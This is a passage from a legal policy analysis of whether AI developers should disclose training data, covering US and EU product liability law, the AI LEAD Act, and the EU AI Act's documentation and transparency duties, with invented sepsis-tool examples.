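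A summary like that wouldn't replace the information in a manual, because a list of large datasets leaves out details such as patients' ages and what the labels mean. But a public list can help with safety in another way. Hattingh defends California's law partly as a precaution, because some risks become apparent only after disclosure, as when an ingredient turns out to be toxic. If researchers found serious errors in a popular medical dataset, they could search a public list for the tools trained on it, which would be easier than collecting hundreds of manuals.

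Orr doubts that a list of contents is enough for accountability, because it doesn't explain the developer's choices. For example, research shows that the way programs select web pages for training can favour older, well-linked, English-language sources from institutions. Instructions for use have the same weakness. A hospital would learn more from the sepsis label if the developer explained why it chose billing records.

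Orr also observes that copyright lawsuits encourage developers to be secretive about their data. If one document had to serve both copyright owners and hospitals, the developer's lawyers would have a reason to keep it vague for everyone. Separate documents would reduce this problem, because copyright owners would find little to sue over in patients' age ranges or the definition of a label.

### Which positions can be combined

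Most of these alternatives rule out the disclosure duty only in their strictest forms. A manual can give results by age group and include a paragraph about the training data, and a regulator can check that paragraph against the full file. Deployers can't tell whether a description is true, which is one of the duty's main weaknesses, and the regulator's check would help with that. Safer design is compatible with these measures as long as a developer can't use the description to excuse a bad design.

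Castro's preference for performance measures is harder to reconcile with Ben-Shahar and Schneider's critique, because a compulsory table of test results is also a mandated disclosure, and a busy clinic can ignore it just as easily. Anyone who rejects data descriptions because nobody reads them has to explain why people would read test results. A single grade might be easier to use, but Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that most complicated choices can be reduced to one score. For example, the updated sepsis model's measured accuracy depended on how sepsis was defined.

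A developer can't publish a fact and also keep it between itself and the regulator. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, suggests a compromise for a different kind of document, the protocols that developers of advanced models write for managing catastrophic risks. Developers would publish the protocols and could black out trade secrets, but the state could challenge those redactions. Trade secrecy alone couldn't justify hiding what the public needs to know about the risks. US law on hazardous chemicals already lets the government contest secrecy claims and lets members of the public petition it to do so. A similar procedure for training data would give the regulator the whole file and everyone else a redacted version.

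### The facts in dispute

Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts. If product liability law or the EU AI Act already makes developers tell deployers about dangers that come from training data, a new duty would add little. If neither does, Castro's position is strong if training data rarely predicts failures that performance tests miss, but much weaker if it often does.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's critique depends on whether anyone at hospitals, banks and employers reads the documents and then acts differently. It also depends on what developers write when the law compels them, because a vague description is useless even to an attentive reader. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also point out that much of the cost of compliance is the same for large and small companies. A duty that would be a minor expense for a company like Epic could therefore discourage a smaller developer from entering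 the market.

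## What product liability law already requires manufacturers to tell users

Neither American nor European product liability law has a specific rule about training data. Both apply to it indirectly, because a developer may have to compensate people harmed by a danger that came from the data and that it should have disclosed. How much a new disclosure duty would add depends on which dangers existing law covers and who can sue over them.

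### The American test for failure to warn

State courts made most American product liability law, so the details vary by state. Under the Restatement (Third), a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving them out makes the product not reasonably safe. The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 US Senate bill that would apply product liability to AI nationwide, uses almost the same test. The injured person must also prove that the missing warning caused the injury.

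A risk is foreseeable if the developer knew of it or should have known, given the science of the time. The first sepsis tool's late alerts were fairly clearly foreseeable, because a competent data scientist could have predicted them from its labels. A warning that some alerts would come late would have given hospitals a reason not to wait for an alert, and the developer could have written it without mentioning the label or the billing codes. A manual that described the label but not the risk of late alerts might be inadequate, because a warning has to convey the risk to the people who use the product.

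Distribution shift is a better argument for describing the data itself. Any developer can foresee that a tool may do worse on patients unlike those it learned from, so a reasonable developer would warn of this. But a warning that "results may vary in other populations" is of little use to a hospital that doesn't know the original population. A patient's lawyer could argue that the warning is adequate only if it also gives the ages of the original patients and the dates and sources of their records. Courts do not appear to have tested this argument.

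Many claims would fail on causation, because the patient must show that the hospital would have acted differently with an adequate warning. Many states help the patient by presuming that users would have heeded such a warning, unless the manufacturer produces evidence that they wouldn't have. This heeding presumption grew out of a comment in the older Restatement (Second), which lets a seller that gives a warning assume that people will read and follow it.

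The presumption that a user would have heeded a warning works well for "do not use a low score to rule out sepsis", because there is only one way to heed it. It helps much less with a table of patients' ages, which doesn't call for any particular action. The injured patient would still need evidence, perhaps from the committee that bought the tool, of what the hospital would have concluded from the table.

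In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a lawsuit over a chatbot, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida described Florida's version of the causation rule. People can't blame an injury on an inadequate warning they didn't read, or on the lack of a warning about a danger they already knew of. If courts applied the same reasoning to a hospital, patients would have weaker claims about the contents of a manual that staff never opened.

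### When the buyer is a hospital

A developer that sells to professionals has some extra defences. Under the sophisticated user rule, a manufacturer needn't warn trained people about dangers their training should have taught them. In 2008 the California Supreme Court applied this rule against an air-conditioning technician who had sued over a toxic gas that forms when refrigerant overheats, because trained technicians could be expected to know about it.

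A developer could make the same argument about distribution shift when the user is a large hospital group that employs data scientists. Those data scientists know that models can fail on unfamiliar patients, but they can't know from their professional training which patients were in this developer's records or how it defined sepsis. The rule therefore excuses a developer more readily for omitting the general warning than for omitting facts that only it has. A small clinic without data scientists is harder to call sophisticated, so the developer might owe it the general warning too.

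The manufacturer of a prescription drug or implant can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. If courts extended this rule to hospital software, the developer could meet its duty by warning hospital staff instead of patients. It is less clear which staff member should receive the warning, because a doctor at the bedside can question an individual alert, but a committee decides whether to buy the tool and where to set its alert threshold.

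In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court held that the manufacturer of a surgical robot had to warn the hospital that bought it as well as the surgeon. That reasoning suits a sepsis tool, because facts about the training data are most useful to whoever chooses and configures the product. But other states don't have to follow Washington.

If the developer gives the right people an adequate warning and they ignore it, the patient's better claim is usually against the hospital or the doctor.

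### Suppliers of components

A hospital tool may contain a general-purpose model from another company. In Florida, a component's manufacturer is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm. The manufacturer can also be liable if it played a substantial part in building the component into a product and this made the product defective.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI chatbot app, and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app's model and supplied computing services that the app needed. Early in the case, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed her claim against Google as a component manufacturer to proceed. It noted that Google would not have been a component supplier if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google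 had made public.

A developer that sells the same general-purpose model to thousands of firms would argue that it had no part in designing the hospital's tool. That argument would be weaker if its engineers had helped adapt the model to medical records. In either case, the firm that built the tool is the natural source of warnings because it knows how hospitals will use it, but it may never have seen a description of the model's training data.

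### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which covers defective products, replaces a law from 1985. Its preamble names AI systems as an example of software and treats their developers as manufacturers, whether the software runs on the user's own computers or over the internet. Information by itself is not a product, so the law would not cover a misleading e-book. Free and open-source software is also exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

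Under the directive, the patient has to prove that the tool was defective but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Besides the instructions, judges consider reasonably foreseeable uses, including some misuse, such as that caused by a lapse of concentration. If a product is meant to prevent damage, they also consider whether it failed to do so. The preamble gives the example of a smoke alarm, which seems similar to a sepsis alarm. One missed case wouldn't prove a defect, because no sepsis alarm catches every case, but a systematic failure in one group of patients might.

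A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant. The developer of the cost-prediction tool would find this defence difficult, because published research had already shown why cost was a poor stand-in for Black patients' needs.

#### Disclosure in court

Under the European Union's product liability directive, a court can order a developer to hand over evidence. According to the preamble, this includes documents that the developer has to create by compiling or classifying what it already holds. The court can also require the developer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. It could therefore order something close to a datasheet, but only after an injury and only as far as the case requires. If the developer doesn't comply, the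 court presumes that the product was defective.

This encourages developers to keep records less than it might seem to. The order covers evidence at the developer's disposal, so a developer that never recorded how it filled in missing values may have nothing to compile. A patient without that evidence can rely on another rule when technical complexity makes a defect or its causal role excessively difficult to prove. Courts then presume whichever point is too hard to prove if the patient shows that it is likely, and the patient doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.

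#### Updates and local training

A tool that a developer supplied before the directive takes effect remains under the 1985 law unless someone later modifies it substantially. A software update or the system's continued learning can count as a substantial modification, for example if it increases the risk and changes the product's performance in a way the developer didn't foresee in the original risk assessment. Routine retraining might not qualify if its effects match what the developer predicted.

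Some hospitals train a tool on their own patients' records, as Mass General Brigham did with the second sepsis model. Under the European Union's rules, changes that the manufacturer authorises remain within its control, so a developer that offers local training as part of its product would probably stay liable for the result, even though the hospital chose the latest records. A hospital that retrained the tool without permission and substantially changed its risks before putting it into use could become the manufacturer of the modified tool.

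### From a missing description to a presumed defect

Courts also presume a defect when a product breaches a relevant safety rule. The preamble gives the example of a product that lacks a legally required means of logging its operation. Leaving a description of training data out of the instructions could have the same effect if the AI Act required the developer to include one.

In an invented case, a sepsis tool misses an infection in an 82-year-old patient, who suffers lasting organ damage. The developer trained the tool on records that included very few patients over 80, and the instructions didn't mention the training data.

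| What the patient needs to establish | How the developer could answer |
|---|---|
| A mandatory safety rule required a description of the data | The AI Act requires it only "when appropriate", and it wasn't appropriate here |
| The instructions did not contain one | A general reference to hospital records was enough |
| The rule was meant to protect against this kind of injury | The rule exists to make AI more transparent |
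| *The court now presumes a defect* | The tool works as well in patients over 80 as in younger ones |
| The patient suffered organ damage | The infection had already caused the damage before the tool could have helped |
| The defect caused the damage | The hospital would have used the tool in the same way |

The patient has a reasonable answer to the point about transparency, because the instructions are supposed to help a hospital use the system properly, and improper use can injure people. The words "when appropriate" are a bigger obstacle, because a developer that left out an item it had some discretion over can argue that there was no breach, whereas leaving out a compulsory safety feature would plainly break the rule.

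The last row of the table is the hardest. Courts presume causation only if the injury is of a kind typical of the defect, or if proof is excessively difficult and a causal link is likely. Much depends on which defect the court has presumed. If the tool is unsafe for older patients, a missed infection is a typical result. If the only defect is a missing paragraph, the patient needs some reason to think the hospital would have read it and acted on it. The directive has no heeding presumption, and courts have not yet interpreted these rules.

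The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. Good test results for patients over 80 would be a strong rebuttal even if the manual contained nothing about the data. This gives developers a reason to test by group, as advocates of performance disclosure want, but hospitals may still not see the results before an injury.

### Who can claim

Only natural persons have a right to compensation under the directive, so a company can't claim for itself. Someone who takes over an injured person's rights, such as an insurer that has paid for treatment, can sue in their place. An organisation can also act for injured people if national or EU law allows it.

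The injury must be one of the following:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself or property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use professionally.

Once the victim has suffered one of these, compensation covers the financial losses that follow, such as lost income.

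A deployer's own losses mostly fall outside this list. If a sepsis tool wastes nurses' time, or a credit model leads a bank to make bad loans, the loss is purely financial and falls on an organisation. According to its preamble, the European Union's directive aims to compensate natural persons, and financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination alone doesn't create liability under it. Deployers have to rely on their contracts or on other national law.

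Someone refused a loan or a job because of a flawed model usually can't claim compensation under the directive either, because neither refusal is one of the listed injuries. The directive therefore puts pressure on developers of medical tools, but hardly any on developers of the hiring and credit systems that raise similar questions about labels and missing groups, so a disclosure duty in safety law would matter more for those systems.

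### National law before the deadline

EU governments have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only three of the 27 member states, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, had finished. Twelve more had draft laws and seven had taken early steps. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

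Germany has since passed a new product liability law. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a vote in the Bundestag, the German parliament, for 8 October. A press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reported that week that the Bundestag had approved the law. According to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), it covers apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December.

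The delays affect claimants because a directive binds governments, so a patient in a country that has missed the deadline generally can't rely on it directly against a private developer. Judges there must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

Countries aren't free to make the directive's rules generally stricter or looser, but Reed Smith found some national differences. Finland will continue to hold manufacturers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered, whereas Germany mostly excuses them. Finland and Sweden have also proposed less demanding wording for the rule on claims that are excessively difficult to prove. That wording could help patients suing over a complex AI system, if courts decide that the directive permits it.

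### Training data in American lawsuits

Garcia's lawsuit is a rare example of a claim that training data made a product dangerous. According to Privacy World's *Artificial Intelligence and the Rise of Product Liability Tort Litigation* (2024), she cited the principle of "Garbage In, Garbage Out", alleging that Character.AI's app was defectively designed because its model was trained on poor-quality datasets known for toxic conversations and sexually explicit material.

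She pleaded failure to warn as a separate claim. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that she asked the court to order warnings that the platform was unsuitable for minors. A parent could act on such a warning without knowing anything about datasets. Her complaint instead used the data to show that the product was badly made.

In May 2025 the court allowed both kinds of claim to proceed. At that stage it had to assume her allegations were true, so it was deciding only whether they could support a case. It treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. As examples of design choices, the court listed the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content. It did not list training data.

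The defendants argued that Garcia should have alleged that she habitually read warnings or monitored her son's use of technology. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida found no authority for this requirement and accepted her allegation that she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known the dangers. The parties reportedly agreed to settle in January 2026, which would leave the claim about training data undecided.

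Later cases have concentrated on other features. K&L Gates' survey *AI Product Liability* (March 2026) describes *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT contributed to his self-harm. The parents focus on safeguards and on how the product should respond to a crisis. Similar cases against OpenAI are proceeding alongside it in California. The survey also covers Nevada's case against MediaLab over a messaging app's lack of protection for children, and a claim by the insurer Nippon Life against OpenAI for the cost of dealing with meritless legal filings written with AI. In K&L Gates' account, none of these claims depends on a developer's failure to describe its data.

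In *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, a woman is suing over a chatbot that altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images. National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) lists claims for defective design, defective manufacture and failure to warn. The case was at an early stage in February 2026.

Lawyers may prefer to attack safeguards because they are easier to connect to an injury. A missing age check is visible to anyone who opens the app. A claimant who blames the training data has to find out what was in it and show that different data would have produced a different answer. Claims about a product's design also help claimants avoid a dispute over whether the chatbot's words are protected speech, according to K&L Gates.

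Product Law Perspective, a law firm's blog written by defence lawyers, raises the question of whether datasets can count as design flaws. It advises companies to tell customers what data their AI systems use and what risks they pose. This is cautious commercial advice, and no court in these cases has made such disclosure a legal duty.

### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, a bill Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle part of the question. Its definition of a system's design includes "the selection of any data used for training a covered product", so a claimant could sue over the choice of data without first persuading a judge that it was a matter of design.

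In most cases the claimant would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This evidence exists for the cost-prediction tool, because Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a different label removed most of the bias. It would be much harder to obtain for a large language model, since few claimants could afford to train a second model on cleaner data for comparison.

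The AI LEAD Act's rules on warnings stay close to existing law. A developer would have to warn only about risks it knew of or could have foreseen, and not about dangers that are open and obvious to ordinary users. It would have no general duty to describe training data. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *AI LEAD Act*, stresses that the bill doesn't prescribe particular steps in developing a system.

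Under the US Senate bill, if another safety statute or regulation required a data description and the developer left it out, the court would have to treat the product as defective with respect to the risks that law was meant to reduce. The bill doesn't mention any way for the developer to rebut this, whereas the EU directive creates a presumption that the developer can rebut. The claimant would still have to prove that the omission caused the harm.

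The bill covers more kinds of harm than the directive, including financial and reputational injury, so a person refused a loan might have a claim. Its headings also refer to harm to businesses, but only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general can sue, which seems to exclude a bank or hospital trying to recover its own losses.

PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as "Introduced" in late August 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

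### Moving the blame to the deployer

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's warning that disclosure can protect the seller applies differently in the United States and Europe. Suppose the manual in the invented case had stated that the training data included few patients over 80, and the hospital had used the tool on the 82-year-old anyway.

In the EU, if the tool is defective, the hospital's mistake doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient. The developer can ask for a reduction only if the patient, or someone for whom the patient is responsible, was at fault. It also can't use a contract to limit its liability to the patient.

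Disclosing the tool's limits in the manual would give the developer little protection against the patient. The developer's better argument would be that the disclosure kept the tool from being defective, but the European Union's preamble states that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Whether a product is defective also depends on what the public at large is entitled to expect, and the public doesn't read hospital manuals.

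The manual could help a developer that has compensated the patient recover money from the hospital. National law may let the developer claim a contribution from others who were at fault, and the manual would be evidence that the hospital had received the relevant facts. The developer and the hospital can also agree in advance who will bear the cost, because the ban on limiting liability protects only the injured person.

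American law makes it easier for the developer to blame the hospital. The developer could argue that it had warned the right professional, or that the hospital already knew of the danger. The argument would be weaker if the developer could reasonably have designed the danger out, since a warning is then no substitute for a safer design. It would also be weaker if the manual gave only the number of older patients without explaining that the tool might miss their infections. Even a weak argument can make a patient's lawsuit longer and more expensive.

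Contracts can shift the cost of lawsuits to customers, whatever the manual contains. A lawyer's commentary, Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), suggests that AI companies should prohibit customers from modifying their models or using them for high-risk purposes such as mental health, employment or finance, and should make customers cover the cost of lawsuits over such changes or uses. A large hospital group might negotiate these terms away, but a small clinic would probably have to accept them.

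The AI LEAD Act would bar a developer's contract with a deployer from waiving rights under the Act or unreasonably limiting liability, although it is unclear whether a promise to reimburse the developer counts as a limit. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system, or if it intentionally misused it contrary to its intended use and caused harm. This would give developers a reason to define the intended use narrowly. A developer could, in the manual, approve the tool only for "patients similar to the training population". That could turn a description of the data into a limit on use, and leave the clinic to decide which patients were similar enough.

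Some transfer of responsibility from developer to hospital is reasonable. A hospital that knows a tool was trained on almost no patients like its own, and still relies on it without testing it, has made a choice that the developer couldn't make for it. The transfer is harder to defend when the data description is too technical for a clinic to use or when the clinic has no better tool. A rule that a data description never counts as a warning would change little for injured patients in the EU. In the United States, it would weaken the argument that the hospital already knew of the danger. A small clinic there would also need protection from contracts that make it pay the developer's legal costs.

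## What the EU AI Act makes developers tell authorities, deployers and the public

Under liability law, a developer has to work out for itself which facts about its data a hospital needs, and it may learn that it chose badly only when someone sues. The EU AI Act specifies what information about training data developers must disclose and to whom. Authorities get the most detail, and deployers get much less.

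Most of these duties concern "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under EU product law. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes hiring and credit scoring. A sepsis tool would probably qualify as a medical device, and a tool that ranks job applicants would qualify under Annex III. Separate rules cover general-purpose models.

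### The file for the authorities

Article 11 requires the developer of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation before selling the system. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the documentation must include datasheets, the format that Gebru and colleagues proposed. These must cover the training data's provenance, scope and main characteristics, and explain how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data. The developer must also describe the validation and testing data, report accuracy for particular groups of people, and state what the system is "designed to optimise for".

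For the first sepsis tool, such a file would have contained the billing codes and the rule for dating the onset of sepsis. The Act requires datasheets only "where relevant", but a developer would struggle to argue that they are irrelevant to a system trained on patients' records.

The file must also show that the data met the standards in the European Commission's *Article 10*. Training, validation and testing data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, given the system's intended purpose. Where that purpose requires it, the data must also reflect the place and setting in which the system will be used. Developers must check the data for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and take appropriate measures against them. Castro opposes rules like these, which govern the data itself, but they protect patients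 even if no one at the hospital reads the manual.

Article 10 requires developers to address their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". For the cost-prediction tool, that would include the assumption that next year's spending can stand in for illness, and the search for bias might then expose the problem. But Article 10 doesn't require the developer to tell the hospital about the assumption.

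Whether the data is representative enough depends largely on the tool's intended purpose, which the developer defines. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition, which covers the context and conditions of use that the developer specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical file. A developer with few records of patients over 80 could look for more, or it could state that the tool is for patients aged 18 to 80, which might make the same data representative enough. In the second case, the hospital would learn about the age limit but not the reason for it.

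Authorities may never read most of these files. The developers of most hiring and credit systems assess their own compliance, so the file stays with them unless an authority asks for it. Annex IV puts a copy of the instructions for use in the same file as the datasheets, so an authority that obtains the file, unlike a hospital, can compare what the developer told its customers with what the developer recorded about the data.

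### The instructions for deployers

Article 13 requires instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that deployers can understand. The developer must always state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. For example, a developer that knows its tool misses more infections in patients over 80 has to tell the hospital, but doesn't have to add that the training data contained few such patients.

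Developers must provide two other items only "when appropriate": the system's performance for specific groups of people and, under Article 13(3)(b)(vi), "specifications for the input data, or any other relevant information" about the training, validation and testing data, taking into account the system's purpose. The Act therefore puts the same condition on training data disclosure as on the results by group that many critics would prefer.

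#### How much discretion the wording leaves

"When appropriate" is looser than "where applicable", the condition that Article 13 attaches to some other items. Whether a system has features that help explain its output is mostly a question of fact, but the developer has to judge whether a disclosure is appropriate, and an authority can disagree. Article 13 ties the right degree of transparency to the duties of both developer and deployer, so an authority could decide that a hospital needed to know the ages of the patients in the training data to carry out its own duties.

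Read literally, the word "or" may allow a developer to specify the input data, meaning the data the system receives in use, and leave out the training data. For example, a sepsis tool's manual might list the inputs it needs as hourly vital signs and laboratory results from adult inpatients, which the hospital has to know to connect the software, without describing the data used to train the tool.

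There are good arguments against that reading. The words "any other" suggest that input specifications are only one example of relevant information, and the list in Article 13 sets the minimum contents of the instructions, which must also be complete. appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, lists both the expected input format and relevant information about the training data, as if developers should supply both. But the guide has no legal authority, and courts can't settle the point until the duty takes effect.

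Article 13 also doesn't specify which facts about the data are relevant. Annex IV lists provenance, labelling and cleaning, and a developer could cite the contrast as evidence that lawmakers meant deployers to receive less. The following invented entries for one sepsis tool show how far two descriptions could differ:

- **Short entry:** "The system learned from the electronic health records of several hospitals. It requires vital signs and laboratory results for adult inpatients."
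- **Long entry:** "The system learned from 250,000 adult visits to three city hospitals between January and May 2023. Four per cent of the patients were over 80. We counted a case as sepsis if the hospital billed it as sepsis, and dated its onset from the first order for antibiotics."

The long entry, unlike the short one, gives a hospital grounds to question the alerts' timing and to test the tool on its oldest patients. An authority could probably object if the manual said nothing about the training data, at least where accuracy clearly depended on which patients were in it, but it would have much more trouble penalising the short entry. A developer therefore has some discretion over whether to describe its data and a great deal over how fully to describe it. That discretion also makes it harder for an injured patient to use a thin description to establish a presumption of defect.

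Some developers have another reason to say little about their data in the instructions, because competitors could read them. The Act requires developers of hiring, credit and most other Annex III systems to upload their instructions to a public EU database. A developer might be willing to give customers the long entry under a confidentiality agreement but put only the short one in the instructions.

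### What deployers must do with the instructions

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to use a high-risk system according to its instructions, have competent people oversee it and monitor how it works. If they have reason to think that following the instructions could create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the developer and the relevant authority.

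Because deployers must follow the developer's instructions, the developer's phrasing matters. "Do not use for patients over 80" restricts what a hospital may do. If the developer instead writes "Four per cent of the patients were over 80", the hospital has no instruction to follow, though a careful reader might learn more from that sentence. Article 26 also doesn't require deployers to test a system on their own cases before relying on it, although such testing would reveal the most about a poor fit.

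A deployer that controls the input data must make sure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the system's purpose. This duty seems to call for a description of the training data. Without one, an employer can't easily tell whether its applicants resemble the people whose data was used to train a hiring tool. But the Act requires the input data to suit the system's purpose, not to match its training data, so a developer could answer that a clear statement of purpose is all the employer needs.

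Deployers must also use the instructions in their assessments. If data protection law requires a deployer to assess the risks to people's privacy and other rights, it must use the information it received under Article 13. The European Commission's *Article 27* adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain deployers must complete before first using a system. They must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms those groups face, "taking into account the information given by the provider", and then notify the authority of the results.

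The fundamental rights assessment is the closest the Act comes to requiring someone to read a description of the training data and draw conclusions from it. A bank that has to describe the risks to young applicants or recent immigrants would benefit from knowing how many of each were in the developer's loan records. If the instructions don't include this, the bank can still complete the assessment, but with less evidence.

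Article 27 covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It doesn't cover most private employers that use a hiring tool. It also applies only to systems listed in Annex III, so a public hospital doesn't have to assess a sepsis tool that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. The Act therefore requires more of a bank that uses AI for credit scoring than of a hospital that uses such a sepsis tool, the example supporters of disclosure rely on most.

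A deployer can also take on the developer's duties. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), this happens when an organisation uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. An employer that used an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants, for example, would need its own technical file. The employer would have to explain in the file how it had used another company's model, but it could describe that model's training data only as far as the model's developer had disclosed it.

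### General-purpose models: the AI Office and firms downstream

The developer of a general-purpose model must document it for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and for firms that build the model into their own products. The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) lists what the documentation for the AI Office must contain, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". The list covers the data's type, provenance, processing, amount, scope and main characteristics, how the developer obtained and selected it, and any measures to detect unsuitable sources or bias. For firms, the European Commission's *Annex XII* page requires only the data's type, provenance and curation methods, meaning how the developer cleaned and processed it.

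The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these rules, combines the two lists in a single Model Documentation Form. The form is part of the chapter by Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*. It divides the information about data as follows:

| Item on the form | AI Office | National authorities | Firms building on the model |
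|---|---|---|---|
| Type of data, such as text or images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Provenance, by tick box | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cleaning and other processing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained, selected and annotated the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | Yes | Yes, less precisely | No |
| Subject areas, regions and languages | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measures to detect unsuitable sources | Yes | Yes | No |
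| Measures to address bias | Yes | Yes | No |

Developers are supposed to give other firms their share of the information without being asked, but authorities receive theirs only on request. A request has to state its legal basis and cover only what the authority strictly needs. One permitted reason is to check a high-risk system that one company has built on another's model.

The provenance boxes offer categories such as web crawling, public datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data and synthetic data. The developers of most large language models could probably tick several, so the answers won't help a firm much in choosing between models. The description of data processing, which has a recommended maximum of 300 words, is likely to be more useful.

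Firms don't receive the information they would most need to judge whether a model suits their users. A company making hiring software for Greek employers would want to know how much Greek text the model had learned from, but the form reserves language coverage for the authorities. Firms also receive only part of the information about a model's heritage, which Chae and colleagues wanted on a safety card. They learn the name of any existing general-purpose model that the developer adapted, but only the authorities learn the name of a model that generated some of the training text. A bank that wanted to avoid using two models with the same ancestor could easily miss the connection.

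If a software firm asks for more information, model developers that sign the chapter promise to provide what it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. Trade secrets remain protected, so the firm might not get a precise answer about Greek. The employer that buys the finished hiring software has no such promise from the developer and depends on whatever the software firm passes on.

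The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that haven't signed the transparency chapter must still provide the information in both annexes but can choose another way to do so. Developers of free and open-source models are largely exempt from this documentation requirement, unless the model is advanced enough for the Act to class it as posing systemic risk.

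### The public summary

Article 53(1)(d) requires every developer of a general-purpose model, including an open-source one, to publish a summary of the content it used for training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must use the Commission's template, which has three sections. One covers the model and the general characteristics of its data, including the size of each type of data, given in broad ranges. Another covers sources, and the third covers processing that matters to people's legal rights, such as steps to respect copyright and remove illegal content.

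The section on sources requires the most detail. Developers must list all large public datasets they used. For material collected from the web, they must name their crawlers and give the collection period and the top 10% of internet domains they collected from. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers must also disclose whether they trained the model on users' interactions with their products.

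The Commission says the summary is meant to help people exercise their rights under EU law. It mentions copyright, data protection, consumer protection, non-discrimination and freedom of science, but not physical safety. To protect trade secrets, the template asks for less detail about some sources than others.

Firms building on a model may nonetheless find information in the summary that isn't in the form. The company making Greek hiring software could look for Greek websites in the list of domains, and use the collection period to check whether the model learned from material that predates a change in employment law. If the developer filled in the template properly, the company might therefore learn more about the data from a public web page than from the documents the Act intends for such firms.

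### When the duties apply

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Those for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026 and August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to its preamble, technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were prepared late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendments did not change the schedule for general-purpose models (Cooley, 2026).

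| Information about data | Recipient | Legal basis | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance, scope, selection, labelling and cleaning of a high-risk system's training data | Authorities | Article 11 and Annex IV, point 2(d) | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Main characteristics of its validation and testing data | Authorities | Article 11 and Annex IV, point 2(g) | The same dates |
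| Input specifications "or any other relevant information" about its data, when appropriate | Deployers | Article 13(3)(b)(vi) | The same dates |
| Type, provenance, processing, amount, scope and selection of a general-purpose model's data, with checks for unsuitable sources and bias | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI | 2 August 2025 |
| Type, provenance and processing of that data | Firms building on the model | Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII | 2 August 2025 |
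| Summary of training content | The public | Article 53(1)(d) | 2 August 2025 |

Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make those models comply with these rules. In August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce them. A developer that fails to publish a summary risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

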